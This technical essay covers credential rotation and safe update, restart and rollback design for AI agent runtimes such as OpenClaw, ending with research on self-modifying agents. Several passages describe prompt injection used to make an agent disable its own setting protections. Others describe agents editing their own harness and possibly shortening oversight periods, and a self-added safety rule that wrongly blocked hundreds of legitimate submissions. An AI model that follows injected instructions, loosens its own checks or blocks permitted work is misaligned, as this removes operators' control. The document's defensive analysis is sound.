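AWS Secrets Manager stores passwords and other credentials, and programs fetch them when they need them. To replace a password, it runs a small separate program called a rotation function. AWS's *Lambda rotation functions* divides the work into four steps:

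1. Create: the function generates a new password and saves it with the label AWSPENDING. The old version keeps the label AWSCURRENT, so programs go on fetching it.
2. Set: the function changes the password in the database to the pending one.
3. Test: the function uses the pending password to access the database.
4. Finish: the function moves the label AWSCURRENT to the new version, and Secrets Manager labels the old version AWSPREVIOUS.

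Before step 2, the function should check that the current password still works and that the current and pending versions belong to the same user on the same database. The second check stops an attacker from using the function to change somebody else's password. If the current password doesn't work, AWS advises abandoning the attempt. That is sensible for a routine replacement, but it means the procedure can't restore access for a program that is already locked out.

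The test in AWS's templates is fairly weak because it only checks that the new password gives read access. A coding agent's new token could pass a similar test even if it didn't let the agent submit code.

Whether the old password still works after step 2 depends on which of two strategies the operator chooses. AWS's *Lambda function rotation strategies* recommends the *single-user* strategy for most purposes. This strategy uses one database account with one password, so the old password stops working at step 2, before anyone has tested the new one. AWS calls the risk of refused logins low and suggests retrying. Open connections survive the change, but as Barking Iguana's *Rotating the Database Password* points out, a program that still holds the old password can't open new ones until it fetches the new password. Under this strategy, the AWSPREVIOUS version, which AWS describes as the "last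 known good version", contains a password that the database now refuses.

The *alternating-users* strategy uses two database accounts with the same permissions, and each rotation changes the password of the account not in use. If programs are using account A, the rotation function sets a new password for account B, tests it, and makes B current. A's password keeps working until the next rotation, so the old and new credentials overlap.

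This overlap has several drawbacks. A stolen password stays useful for longer. With monthly rotation, a password set on 1 January is replaced on 1 February but works until 1 March. The function also needs a superuser's credential, because most accounts can't create copies of themselves. And the two accounts can end up with different permissions. If an administrator gives A a new permission and forgets B, the agent will fail at some of its work every other month, and a test that only reads data may not reveal why.

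AWS's *How to implement single-user secret rotation using Amazon RDS admin credentials* describes a third arrangement, for organisations that forbid both duplicate accounts and users changing their own passwords. An administrator's credential changes the single account's password. The old and new passwords still never work at the same time, but that credential can set another password if the new one fails.

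### A crash after each step

Many services let one account hold two tokens at once, so an agent can keep its old token working while it sets up a new one, without a second account. Suppose the agent from the opening example replaces its token this way. It has already told an outside observer about the change and checked that the old token will stay valid even if the attempt fails. Its machine may crash at any point.

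| Last step before the crash | Tokens the issuer accepts | What the restarted agent should do | Can it still report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a unique request number | Old | Request a new token under that number | Yes, with the old token |
| The issuer creates the new token, but the agent has not saved it | Both, but the agent has only the old one | Repeat the request under the same number | Yes, with the old token |
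| The agent saves the new token next to the old one | Both | Test the new token on all three of its jobs | Yes, with the old token |
| The new token passes the tests | Both | Repeat the tests, then switch | Yes, with either token |
| The agent switches its settings to the new token | Both | Log in afresh with the new token, and switch back if that fails | Yes, with either token |
| The issuer revokes the old token | New | Check that the issuer refuses the old token, delete it from the disk and report success | Yes, with the new token |

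At every point, the agent's disk holds at least one token that works. In the opening example, the agent kept only the new token, which didn't work. The table assumes that the agent restarts. If it doesn't, the observer has to raise the alarm when its deadline passes.

The last step, revoking the old token, is the only irreversible one. The agent can make it safer by using the new token to send the revocation request. If the new token has stopped working since the test, the issuer will reject the request and the old token will remain valid.

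### Why every step must be safe to repeat

After a crash, the agent needs to know which row of the table applies. It can save a note after each step, but if it crashes between completing a step and saving the note, the note will be one step behind and the agent may repeat that step. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

Requesting a token is not naturally idempotent. An agent that keeps crashing and requests a token five times could create five valid tokens but hold only the last. The other four are security risks and may use up the issuer's token limit. The request number prevents this if the issuer recognises it and returns the same token again. In AWS's *Rotation by Lambda function*, the create step first checks whether it has already saved a password under a similar number, the ClientRequestToken. Some issuers show a new token only once,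 so an agent that loses it has to find it in the issuer's list, revoke it and create another.

The wording of the other steps also affects whether they are safe to repeat. "Make token 8 current" is safe, but "swap the current and spare tokens" is not, because the second swap undoes the first. Similarly, "revoke token 7" is safe, but "revoke my oldest token" is dangerous because on the second attempt the oldest token may be the only one left.

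Saving the new password before setting it protects against a worse failure, in which the rotation function changes the database and then crashes before saving the password, so nobody knows it. With the pending version saved, a restarted function can try it. An error message in a 2020 AWS support article refers to failed logins with the "previous, current, or pending secret", which suggests that the template tries all three.

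An unfinished rotation can also block the next one. If the AWSPENDING label is still on a version that never became current, Secrets Manager treats the rotation as still in progress and returns an error to any later attempt. This keeps two rotations from interfering with each other, but like a lock without a time limit, the label can stay in place after a rotation has failed. AWS advises administrators to check which versions still work and, if rotation keeps failing, to clear the label. An agent's operators should receive an alert when a rotation is blocked, because otherwise they might not find out until the old credential expires.

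### Refresh tokens and the lost reply

Some issuers allow almost no overlap between the old and new credentials. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on a person's account without having the person's password. The program receives an *access token*, which usually expires soon, and often a *refresh token*, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Someone who steals a refresh token can keep exchanging it.

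RFC 9700, a 2025 set of security recommendations from the IETF, an internet standards body, includes a defence called *refresh-token rotation*. Each time a program uses its refresh token, the server issues a new one and cancels the old one, but keeps a record linking the two. If a thief copies the token, both the thief and the real program will try to use it, and one of them will eventually present a cancelled token. The server can't tell which one is the thief, so it cancels the newest refresh token as well. This stops the attack, but the real program then needs a new authorization, which often requires a person to log in.

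The same rule can lock out an honest program if one reply goes missing:

1. The agent sends refresh token R1.
2. The server cancels R1, creates R2 and sends it.
3. The network loses the reply, or the agent crashes before saving R2.
4. The agent still has only R1, so it sends R1 again.
5. The server receives a cancelled token, treats this as a sign of theft and cancels R2.

This is the generals' problem again, since the server can't be sure that its reply arrived. The agent is locked out even if it doesn't retry, because it never received R2. But its last access token may still work for a while, and the agent should use it to report the problem before retrying. According to notes by the developer hhow09, the login provider Okta responds to a reused refresh token by also cancelling every access token issued since the user logged in. With such a provider, an agent that retried first would lose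 the access token it needed to send the report.

Two processes of one agent can cause the same lockout without any network fault. If both read R1 from disk and try to exchange it, the second attempt looks like the use of a stolen credential. So only one process should handle the exchange, and it should save R2 before doing anything else.

A server could reduce the risk by accepting R1 for another 30 seconds and returning R2 again. The IETF's description of rotation includes no such grace period. A thief who uses R1 within those 30 seconds would get a working token without raising an alarm. Alternatively, the server could accept R1 until the agent first uses R2, which would show that the reply had arrived. An honest agent could then retry for as long as it needed, but if it sat idle for a week before using R2, a thief could use R1 throughout that week.

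The IETF also recommends a method without rotation, in which the server ties the refresh token to a cryptographic key that only one copy of the program holds. The token is useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. The agent can keep the same refresh token, so a lost reply does no harm. This seems the better choice for an agent that runs unattended, although it moves part of the problem to the key. An agent that loses its key in a disk failure is locked out, a thief who controls the agent's machine can probably use the key there, and the key will eventually need replacing as well.

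Some designs use both methods. oid4pay's *Refresh token contract (RFC 9700 §2.2.2 + RFC 9449 §5)*, documentation for a payment project, describes a design that ties the token to a key and also rotates it. If a cancelled token appears, the server revokes all related tokens and alerts the on-call staff. A lost reply could still lock an agent out, but the server would alert the operators without the agent having to send a message.

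### Changing the root key of the internet's address book

The agent can check which of its own tokens work, but the operators of the DNS root had to replace a key that other people had stored on machines all over the world.

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS, so that a forged address fails a check. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, do the checks, which depend on one key at the top of the system, the root key-signing key. Every resolver that checks signatures needs its own copy of the public part of that key. If the operators start signing with a new key, a resolver that has only the old one will reject all the answers it checks. Its users may then be unable to look up the site that offers the correct key.

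The RFC 5011 procedure lets resolvers learn a new key automatically. The operators publish the new key with a signature from the old one. A resolver that sees the new key and can verify it starts a timer, and adds the key to its trusted list if the key is still there and still verifies for 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an attacker who published a false key would have to keep control of the system for more than a month before resolvers trusted it. The delay also stops the real operators from introducing a new key quickly this way.

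The first change of the root's key was planned for October 2017. A new feature was used to find out whether resolvers were ready. With this feature, a resolver includes short identifiers of its trusted keys in its queries to the root servers, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) describes the results. It is by Wessels and Arends, who work for Verisign and ICANN, the two organisations that carry out the change. Only a few resolvers sent these signals, and some signals made no sense. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used. Others reported the new key at one time and only the old key at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared one internet address.

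The operators postponed the change for a year. They used the time to study the signals and to contact developers whose software did not include the new key and operators whose resolvers seemed to lack it. The change took place on 11 October 2018. Wessels and Arends report a few disruptions, which they say the affected organisations could have prevented by preparing better. They report no sign that the mechanism itself had failed.

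### How far to trust a readiness signal

The 2017 signals were a poor basis for estimating how many users were at risk. They came from a small group that may not have resembled other resolvers, and they didn't show how many people relied on each one, so a large internet provider's resolver could look the same as one on somebody's laptop. They were more useful as a warning, because the operators followed them up and found software that lacked the new key. Postponing the change was reasonable because the old key still worked and, as far as anyone knew, nobody had stolen it. Nobody can say how many users the delay protected, because the change happened only once.

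By 2026 many more resolvers were sending signals, and more than 95% of them reported trusting the next key, KSK-2024, about 500 days after its publication. But about 3.5% still reported trusting the original 2010 key, which the operators had revoked in 2019. Evidently, some resolvers either don't follow the automatic process or still send incorrect signals.

A correct signal can also go out of date. Wessels and Arends advise administrators to check that the resolver has permission to write to the directory where it stores its keys. A resolver without this permission might learn the new key, report that it is ready, and then lose the key at its next restart. An agent can have the same fault if it holds a new token in memory but failed to save it. The agent should therefore restart and log in with the new token before anyone revokes the old one.

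The second change took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN said it had gone as planned, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, so for three months it could presumably go back to the old key if a serious problem appeared.

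The operators had intended to change the key every three years, but eight years passed. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies at which staff create and use the key in person. The operators generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the hardware that protected it. An agent's operators can make a similar, smaller mistake by issuing a one-year token through an account that closes in a month.

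### When somebody has stolen the credential

Keeping the old credential active during an overlap period is the wrong procedure after a theft, because the thief can use it too. Even a ten-minute overlap may be too long, since a program can delete a database in seconds. Revoking the old credential at once stops the thief but may also lock out the agent.

The right choice depends mostly on what the token can do. If it can only read code that is already public, an hour of overlap does very little harm. If it can delete customer records, the operators should revoke it at once and accept that the agent will stop. Where stopping is dangerous, as with an agent that runs a boiler, somebody should take over the equipment first. Some issuers also let the operators reduce a token's permissions without cancelling it. They could then leave the agent able only to send alerts, although the thief could send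 false ones.

Issuing a replacement also needs more care after a theft. If the agent can use its old token to request a new one, so can the thief, and the thief's new token may keep working after the operators revoke the old one. The operators have to find every token created since the theft and cancel any they don't recognise. They should authorise the replacement with a credential the thief has never had, and only after making sure the thief no longer controls the agent's machine.

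A standby credential removes much of the conflict. If the agent's operators have already created and tested a second token, they can revoke the stolen one immediately and give the agent the other. The DNS root had a similar standby key for 20 months. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 10 February 2025 as the date when resolvers should have begun to trust KSK-2024, which did not sign the root until October 2026. If someone had stolen the old key during that time, the root's operators could have switched without another 30-day wait.

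A standby token is one more thing to steal, and a thief will probably take both tokens if they are on the same disk. The standby can also expire unnoticed. The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, so an unused refresh token makes a poor standby.

The agent should report a suspected token theft, but it probably shouldn't be free to revoke its only token on suspicion alone, because an attacker could then disable the agent by faking the evidence. Operators who can't respond quickly could let a supervisor revoke the token when the evidence is strong, for example when the issuer's records show requests from a machine that isn't theirs.

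### Emergency accounts

If the agent has no valid token and no standby, somebody else has to restore its access. An *emergency account*, also called a break-glass account, is a login that people keep for when ordinary access fails. Its holder can sign in to the issuer, cancel the agent's tokens and create a new one.

At least two people should be able to use the account, so that a repair doesn't have to wait when one of them is away. They should keep its password or security key somewhere that doesn't depend on the company's usual login system. If they kept it in a password manager that staff open through that system, they couldn't get to it when the system failed. They also need to practise, as Cloudflare's staff did after its outages in 2025.

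The agent should not be able to change this account, for three reasons. A mistake in one operation could otherwise disable both the agent's access and the means of restoring it. An attacker who took over the agent could lock the operators out. And an agent that can reset the account's password can also use the account. A written instruction not to change the account is weak protection, as the PocketOS deletion showed, so the issuer has to enforce the restriction by refusing the agent's requests.

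An agent's indirect powers over the emergency account are easy to overlook. Even if the agent can't change the account itself, it may be able to change the recovery email address, edit the policy that grants the account's permissions, or delete the project that contains it. AWS's alternating-users strategy carries a similar risk because it needs a superuser's credential. If the agent ran the rotation itself, that credential might let it change every other account in the database. It is safer to give the credential to a separate rotation function that can perform only the four steps and that the agent can't edit.

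Emergency accounts are a security risk because they are powerful and so rarely used that a theft could go unnoticed. The account should therefore be able to manage the agent's tokens but not read the company's data, and every login should alert several people through a channel the agent doesn't control. The company can also require two people to approve each use, which protects against one careless or dishonest holder. There should then be at least three holders, so that one person's absence doesn't delay the repair.

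The emergency credential also needs replacing after each use and whenever a holder leaves. The holders can use the same overlap by creating a second credential, logging in with it, issuing a token to a test agent, and then revoking the first. As with updates to a restoring program, they should do this while the agent is stable.

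## How deployed AI agent runtimes update and restart themselves

OpenClaw, the program involved in most of the agent outages described earlier, now has many of the safeguards those agents lacked. Its gateway, the process that connects the model to chat services and tools, checks new settings before using them and reports back after a restart. Its updater tests new software on copied data. The developers changed several of these mechanisms during 2026, so descriptions of them need a date or a version number. Version numbers start with the year and month.

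### Checking a change to the settings

By July 2026 the gateway accepted a settings file only if the whole file matched a *schema*, a formal list of the permitted settings and the type of value each one takes. A single unknown setting keeps the gateway from starting. OpenClaw's documentation from that month tells agents to look up a setting in the schema before editing it, and to send the edit through the gateway:

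1. The agent asks for the current settings and receives them with a hash of the file.
2. It sends its edit together with that hash.
3. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the hashes differ and the gateway rejects the edit.

Only edits sent through the gateway get this protection against two writers overwriting each other.

The gateway also rejects a write that would shrink the settings file by more than half, unless the request explicitly allows it. This guards against an agent that receives a cut-off copy of the settings, changes one line and saves the fragment as the whole file. If the real file has 200 lines, this check rejects a fragment of 80 lines but not one of 120. A separate rule rejects partial edits that would shorten a list, unless the agent names that list as one to replace.

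Each client can send three edits a minute, and the gateway waits at least 30 seconds between restarts. These limits give people time to notice an agent stuck in a loop but don't end the loop, and the agent could still send 180 edits an hour.

None of these checks shows that a setting works. The gateway saves a last-known-good copy of its settings after each successful startup, so, like feralghost's watcher, it could presumably save a copy with a wrong model name. It does not save a copy in which asterisks have replaced a password. An agent could easily cause that replacement by reading settings with the secrets hidden and writing them back.

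A setting can also be saved but not yet in use. In October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, a request to create or change an agent reported success only once the running gateway had applied it. If another edit overwrote a change before it took effect, the gateway could report the overwritten change as "superseded". If preparations for a restart failed, the gateway left the restart pending and didn't retry, so somebody had to fix the problem.

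According to the same page, a new password for the gateway itself takes effect without a restart, and the old one stops working at once. Programs that connected with the old password have to reconnect, and the gateway cancels work it accepted under that password. Devices that were paired separately and hold their own tokens stay connected, so an operator can pair a second device before letting an agent change the password. The gateway does, however, keep using its old encryption certificate if the replacement is incomplete or invalid.

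### Who restores the last good settings

Until May 2026, OpenClaw's gateway repaired a broken settings file by itself. An early edition of OpenClaw's *Configuration* guide describes how the gateway set the broken file aside, restored the last-known-good copy and logged the reason. The gateway also warned the agent at its next turn so that the agent wouldn't repeat the mistake. If every error concerned a plugin, the gateway left the file alone, because restoring the whole file would have undone unrelated settings.

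As of version 2026.5.3, according to OpenClaw's release notes, the gateway no longer restores an invalid file at startup or while running. The repair command "openclaw doctor --fix" does it instead. The notes give no reason for the change.

There is a good case for automatic restoration. An agent whose gateway won't start can't run the repair command or ask anyone else to, and most of the people who run these agents don't have staff on call. With automatic restoration, an agent that breaks its settings at 3 am can be working again a minute later.

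The last-known-good copy of the settings file may not be safe to restore automatically. Suppose an operator removes a stranger from the list of people who may give the agent orders, but makes a typing error elsewhere in the file. If the gateway has not restarted successfully since the last good copy was saved, automatic restoration puts the stranger back, because the gateway cannot distinguish deliberate changes from mistakes. Restoration code can also have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-53856*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that version 2026.4.23 restored the settings file with permissions that let other users of the same machine read it. Version 2026.4.24 fixed this.

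The newer policy is less disruptive than it may appear, because a running gateway ignores an invalid edit and keeps its current settings. But the invalid file stays on the disk, so a typo made at 2 pm may have no effect until a restart that night, when the gateway won't start. The agent in *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, which wrote an invalid setting directly into the file and then restarted, would probably still take itself offline today.

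Refusing to start seems right where operators use the file to enforce security. For a personal assistant that runs overnight, restoring the file automatically and alerting the owner seems better. The choice could be a setting.

By September 2026 there was a partial exception. According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and probes*, the gateway converts some outdated setting names at startup if the whole file is valid after the conversion. If the file is still invalid and a person is at the keyboard, the program can offer to run the repair command. Otherwise it prints the command and stops. OpenClaw has also published a version of this page in which the gateway leaves outdated names unchanged and refuses to start, so operators need the documentation for their installed version.

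### From staging to verification

OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater in February, switched off by default. The process had become much more elaborate by September, when OpenClaw's *How an update runs* described these phases:

| Phase | What the updater does | Is the old gateway running? |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Installs the new version in a temporary place | Yes |
| Validating | Checks the settings and plugins, and runs a canary | Yes |
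| Activating | Stops the gateway, swaps the software and converts the stored data | No |
| Restarting | Starts the new version | No |
| Verifying | Checks that the new version is healthy | No |

The canary is a second gateway that runs the new version on copies of the settings, databases and plugins. It first tests any data conversion on these copies. The updater switches off the canary's chat connections and scheduled jobs, because otherwise both gateways might answer the same message. The canary then has five minutes to start and report that it is ready.

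Running the canary on a copy of the real database is a good test for the most common kind of upgrade failure that Zhang and colleagues found, in which one version misreads data that another wrote. The copy will contain the old record that causes the crash, which an invented test database might lack. The canary never tries to log in to Telegram, so it can't show whether the new version can do so.

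If validation fails, the updater can ask a language model to fix the problem in the disposable copies, and then repeats the failed check. If the fix doesn't work, the updater discards the new version. The old gateway keeps running throughout.

An OpenClaw agent can start an update from a chat, even though the update will stop the gateway that the agent runs in. The gateway therefore hands the update to a separate helper process that keeps running after the gateway stops. The agent gets a reply that the handoff has started, which doesn't mean the update has worked. If OpenClaw can't find a service manager to restart the gateway afterwards, it refuses the handoff and returns a command for a person to run.

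After the restart, the updater checks that the gateway is running under its service manager, passes a series of 12 health probes, and reports the expected version. It also checks that the gateway's plugins and chat channels are ready. Without the version check, an old process that never stopped could pass all the other checks. None of these checks sends a question to a model, so an update that broke the connection to the model provider might still pass.

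The old version of the updater does all of this checking, so improvements to the updater only help from the update after the one that delivers them. Version 2026.8.2 wrongly refused to update on Linux machines without a service manager, and the release that fixed this could not help because the faulty updater had to install it. OpenClaw's later documentation advises people to install by hand if an older updater blocks the first step. This workaround is simple, but an unattended agent may lack the information to use it.

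Installing OpenClaw updates by hand has its own risk. According to OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery*, the updater keeps the previous version during activation, but a plain installation with npm, the standard package tool, does not.

### When the updater refuses to roll back

If verification fails, the updater can restore the old version and check that it runs. In September 2026, it did so only if it still had the old package, the data format had not changed, and nobody had edited the settings since the update. Devices with two software slots have the same difficulty with data that both versions share.

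Each OpenClaw database stores a number that identifies its data format. The updater compares these numbers before and after an update and refuses to roll back if any has changed, because the old version of the software might misread the new format. It also refuses if it can't read a number, because it doesn't treat an unknown format as unchanged.

OpenClaw keeps some original data from before a conversion, but warns that this is not a full backup.

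An operator's edit also blocks rollback, because rolling back would undo the edit. Suppose the operator sees the agent behaving oddly just after an update activates and removes its permission to send email. If a check then fails, rolling back would restore the settings from before the update, including that permission. The updater therefore blocks the rollback and reports which file changed.

The updater has to distinguish that edit from its own changes, since it also modifies the file when it converts the settings for the new version. It records the file's contents before and after the conversion. If the current file still matches the converted version, nothing else has changed it, and the updater can restore the exact earlier contents. It holds a lock and repeats the comparison just before writing. Restoring the earlier contents also restores the record of which version last wrote the file.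 OpenClaw's troubleshooting guide from May explains that an older copy of OpenClaw refuses some operations on settings written by a newer one. The updater also makes the restored file readable only by its owner, which avoids the fault described in CVE-2026-53856.

After a refusal, the updater tries to repair the new version in place, again with the help of a language model, which it reaches through the operator's own model provider. If the update broke the agent's access to that provider, the repair may fail for the same reason, and somebody will then have to step in.

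These refusals are reasonable, but they make rollback unavailable after many of the larger updates, which are probably the most likely to need it. The canary therefore has to catch most of the serious faults in advance. An operator who wants to be able to reverse such an update needs a full backup from before it, and has to accept losing whatever the agent did afterwards.

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, treats later edits differently. It saves checkpoints of the files it works on, and its rollback is designed to keep the edits a user has made since the checkpoint. This suits project files, where a person can check the result and resolve any conflict. It would be riskier for the agent's own runtime settings, because the operator's edit might use a setting that exists only in the new version, and under OpenClaw's strict schema the restored gateway would then fail to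 start. Saving the edit in a separate file for someone to reapply would preserve it, but the email permission in the example would be back in force until they did.

### From the restart record to the message

OpenClaw's restart record connects the old gateway to the new one. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, from July 2026, and the September account of the updater together give the sequence for an update that an agent requests:

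1. Before the old gateway exits, it writes the record to disk.
2. The new gateway starts and finds the record marked "restart-health-pending". It does not announce success yet.
3. The helper finishes its health checks and writes the result into the same record.
4. The gateway, which has been rereading the record, posts the outcome in the chat where the request came from and gives the agent one turn to continue its work.

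The pending state is the best part of this design. A new process that can read its own restart record is running, but it may have no working chat channels or the wrong version of a plugin. Without the pending state, the new process would report success as soon as it started. The gateway sends the message, but a separate process determines whether that message can report success.

No message reaches the chat if the new gateway never starts or if the helper stops before it writes a result. The status command on the machine then shows the update as pending or failed, but this helps only someone who already suspects a problem. The user still needs an outside monitor that alerts them if no result arrives by a deadline.

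The July documentation also describes what happens to work in progress. A gateway that receives a restart request rejects new messages with an error, rather than dropping them silently, and waits up to five minutes for current tasks to finish. It marks any unfinished tasks, and the new gateway resumes them within seconds of starting, with a note to the agent that a restart interrupted it. If resuming a task fails, the new gateway tries up to three more times, using one identifier for all attempts so that a lost reply can't start the same recovery twice.

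The note shows the agent that it has already begun the task, so the restart loop that SynapseAI described should be less likely. If the conversation broke off at a point where continuing might be unsafe, such as a pending approval, the gateway prompts the user to resend the request.

### The brake on repeated crashes

In July 2026, if an OpenClaw gateway had three unclean starts within five minutes, it held back its automatic side services at the next start. If a faulty side service was causing the crashes, this gave the gateway a chance to stay up long enough for someone to repair it. The gateway returned to normal once those unclean starts were more than five minutes old.

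The brake engages only after three bad starts within five minutes, so a gateway that fails every three minutes could keep failing all night. The brake also doesn't stop restarts, so it would not have ended the cycle in *How I Took Myself Offline*. Ending that cycle required a limit on restarts in the service manager.

A limit of that kind leaves the agent stopped, which is safer but means it can't tell its user what has happened. A gateway running with the brake on may have the same problem if the side services include the chat channels, as they do in the updater's canary.

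### Settings an agent may not change

All of these mechanisms are designed for an agent that makes accidental errors. But an agent that reads web pages and email can also encounter a *prompt injection*, text written by an attacker to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. If the agent is allowed to edit its own settings, the attacker can try to make it switch off its protections, and the change will survive a restart.

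OpenClaw's gateway originally blocked models from changing any setting on a forbidden list. Two advisories from 2026 describe how the list failed. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, published on 25 April, the list left out settings for the agent's sandbox, the gateway's login and encryption, and enabling plugins, along with several others that only an operator should control. Version 2026.4.20 added them.

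The list of settings that an agent could not change was incomplete. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, the developers maintained it by hand while the number of settings kept growing. Sensitive settings remained open, including some that affected which commands the agent could run and where it forwarded credentials. Version 2026.4.23 replaced it with a list of the settings that an agent may change, and the gateway now refuses changes to any others.

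Letting an agent change only the settings on a list follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the developers add a setting and forget to list it, the agent can't change it. However, agents will sometimes have to ask a person to make a harmless change.

The April advisory rates the flaw's severity as medium. To exploit it, an attacker had to get instructions to a model that already had access to the gateway tool, which OpenClaw reserves for the owner's sessions. The flaw matters for fallback because the list of forbidden settings omitted the login settings, so an attacker could have changed them and locked out both the operator and the agent.

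A list of permitted settings restricts only one way of changing the configuration. An agent that can run commands or write files outside a sandbox may be able to edit the settings file directly, as the agent in *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)* did, and the gateway applies direct edits if they are valid. To prevent this, the operator has to deny the agent write access to the file. Even a permitted setting can stop the agent working if it is given a wrong value.

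A new version of a plugin may request more access than the old one. According to OpenClaw's notes for version 2026.8.1, the updater keeps the old version running until someone approves the added access. The general option for answering "yes" to every prompt doesn't count as approval, so an unattended update can't give a plugin more access.

### How much outsiders have tested

Almost everything above about the updater, the restart record and the brake comes from OpenClaw's documentation, which describes how the software should behave. The documentation openly covers limits, such as what the canary can't check, but gives no figures for how often updates fail or rollbacks succeed.

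The advisories are better evidence because they concern faults in released versions. They show that the guard on settings failed twice and that the process for restoring settings had a security flaw, but not whether the replacements work. A new list of permitted settings could also include one that should be blocked.

Operators' accounts cover only the simplest cases. Cai returned to an earlier version by hand without trouble. *Update rollback protocol production software* describes an operator who moved to version 2026.4.23 in April after abandoning an earlier attempt. The operator wrote down the version to go back to, made a full backup, installed the new version with npm, searched the logs for a known error and sent test messages through the chat channels. Everything worked within 15 minutes, so the account includes no test of the rollback. Version 2026.4.23 also restored settings files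 with the wrong permissions. Test messages could not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only during a recovery.

An operator can test the rest on a spare machine with a copy of the agent and test accounts. One useful test is to start an update from a chat and kill the helper before it finishes its checks. The chat should receive no success message, and the status command should show the update as pending. A second test is to edit the settings, for example by removing a permission, and then make verification fail. The updater should refuse to roll back, and the permission should still be absent.

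## Experiments on AI agents that revise themselves

OpenClaw's documentation gives no failure rates, but researchers published some figures in 2026 from tests in which agents rewrote their own code, added to their own instructions or switched to new versions of their skills. Most of the tests measured how well the agents did their work. Two measured rollback directly, both on simulated robots. None of the tests replaced a credential or cut off an agent's means of reporting.

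### A kernel that reloads the agent's code

An agent's *harness* is the program around its language model. It sends the model each request, controls the model's input, and carries out the actions the model chooses. In *BOXBOX*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its whole harness partway through a job, while the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed the same.

A faulty harness could cut the agent off from its own model, so the agent doesn't make the switch itself. A separate program called the kernel acts as the supervisor:

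1. The agent asks for a review. The kernel pauses the agent's work and saves its conversation and other records.
2. A separate session of the model reads those records and edits the harness if it finds a reason to. It may not edit the project that the agent is working on.
3. The kernel checks that the new harness loads, can run the task and can take over the saved state.
4. The kernel gives the new harness a copy of that state and keeps the original. The old harness keeps its connection to the terminal until the new one has imported the copy.
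5. If the switch fails, the kernel keeps or restores the old harness, and the work continues.

The new harness stays provisional until the agent next asks for a review. If the new harness fails before then, the kernel restores the last confirmed harness and its state, and starts a review of the fault. The agent normally has to wait 30 minutes between reviews, which gives slower faults some time to appear. However, the initial harness sets this wait, and the agent can edit the harness, so it could apparently shorten the provisional period.

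In each of the experiment's 50 tasks, the goal was to make real software run faster without breaking it. Every method had three runs per task, with four hours per run.

| Method | When the harness changes | Speed-up | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Harness | Never | 1.44 times | $23.22 |
| Harness Evolution | Beforehand, on other tasks | 1.28 times | $24.56 |
| Harness Scaling | Between attempts, under an outside controller | 1.54 times | $12.98 |
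| BoxBox | During the task, when the agent asks | 1.70 times | $16.43 |

The experiment measured task performance but did not measure recovery separately. Tan and colleagues report a median of five reviews per run, but this count includes both reviews that the agent requested and reviews that followed a fault. The results don't show how many new harnesses the kernel rejected or how often it restored an old one. A run with several recoveries could score the same as a run with none. The experiment shows that agents can do useful work while rewriting their harness under a kernel, but not how reliably the kernel recovers from a bad rewrite. Measuring that would require breaking the harness on purpose, with and without the kernel.

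The kernel's standard for a good harness is also rather low, since it confirms any harness that runs until the next review without a fault. One of the comparison runs shows a kind of failure this standard could miss. During its training, Harness Evolution had added a rule, meant as a safety precondition, that blocked the agent from submitting work without evidence of an improvement. On one test task, the rule looked for the evidence in the wrong directory. The agent kept repairing the evidence, which was not the problem, and the harness blocked 473 submissions over 3 hours and 46 minutes, locking the agent out of the one service it needed.

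That harness was fixed for the whole run, so the agent couldn't correct it. Under BoxBox, the agent could have asked for a review and removed the rule. But the kernel would probably not have stepped in by itself, because a refused submission is not a crash.

The repair may have a circular dependency too, as in OpenClaw's model-assisted repairs, because the reviews an agent requests run on the current harness. Keeping an older harness only for reviews would avoid this.

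In a smaller test on 14 tasks, limiting the agent to a preset list of editable parts reduced the speed-up from 1.58 to 1.35. OpenClaw's list of permitted settings is a similar restriction, so it may have a similar effect, although 14 tasks are too few to estimate that effect well. Tan and colleagues call BoxBox a research prototype and want human oversight of harness changes before anyone activates them in production.

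### A gate on rules the agent writes for itself

BoxBox's kernel checks that a change runs, but not that it is an improvement or that it leaves other abilities intact. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate that tests for both.

Here the agent may change only its written instructions. After a failure, it can write a new rule, such as "check the account balance before making a transfer". The rule applies provisionally while the gate tests it and becomes permanent only if it passes. The agent has no tool for editing the gate, the evaluator that scores its work, or the stored cases used in the test.

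The gate replays up to three past sessions that failed in the way the rule is meant to fix, and up to two protected sessions, which had gone well by at least some measures. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures. A rule passes if it raises the target score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more. For example, the gate rejects a rule that raises the target score by 0.20 but lowers a score in a protected session by 0.08.

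The group ran agents with and without this system on four sets of tasks using four models, which gave 16 matched pairs, with four trials of each task. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate rejected 1,062. It decided 383 of the rejections by replaying sessions. In 211 of these, or 55%, the rule had helped with the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work.

The 55% is a share of rejections. Replay also led to 420 acceptances, so these rules were about 26% of all rules decided by replay. That is still a large share, and a gate that checked only whether the original failure had improved would have accepted them all.

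Some of the damage may have been bad luck. An agent can do the same task slightly worse on a second attempt without any new rule, and the group didn't measure how often repeated replays would reach the same verdict. Suppose the gate compares five scores in each of two protected sessions, and each score has a 2% chance of falling by 0.05 for no reason. If these chances are independent, the gate will reject a harmless rule

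$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%$$

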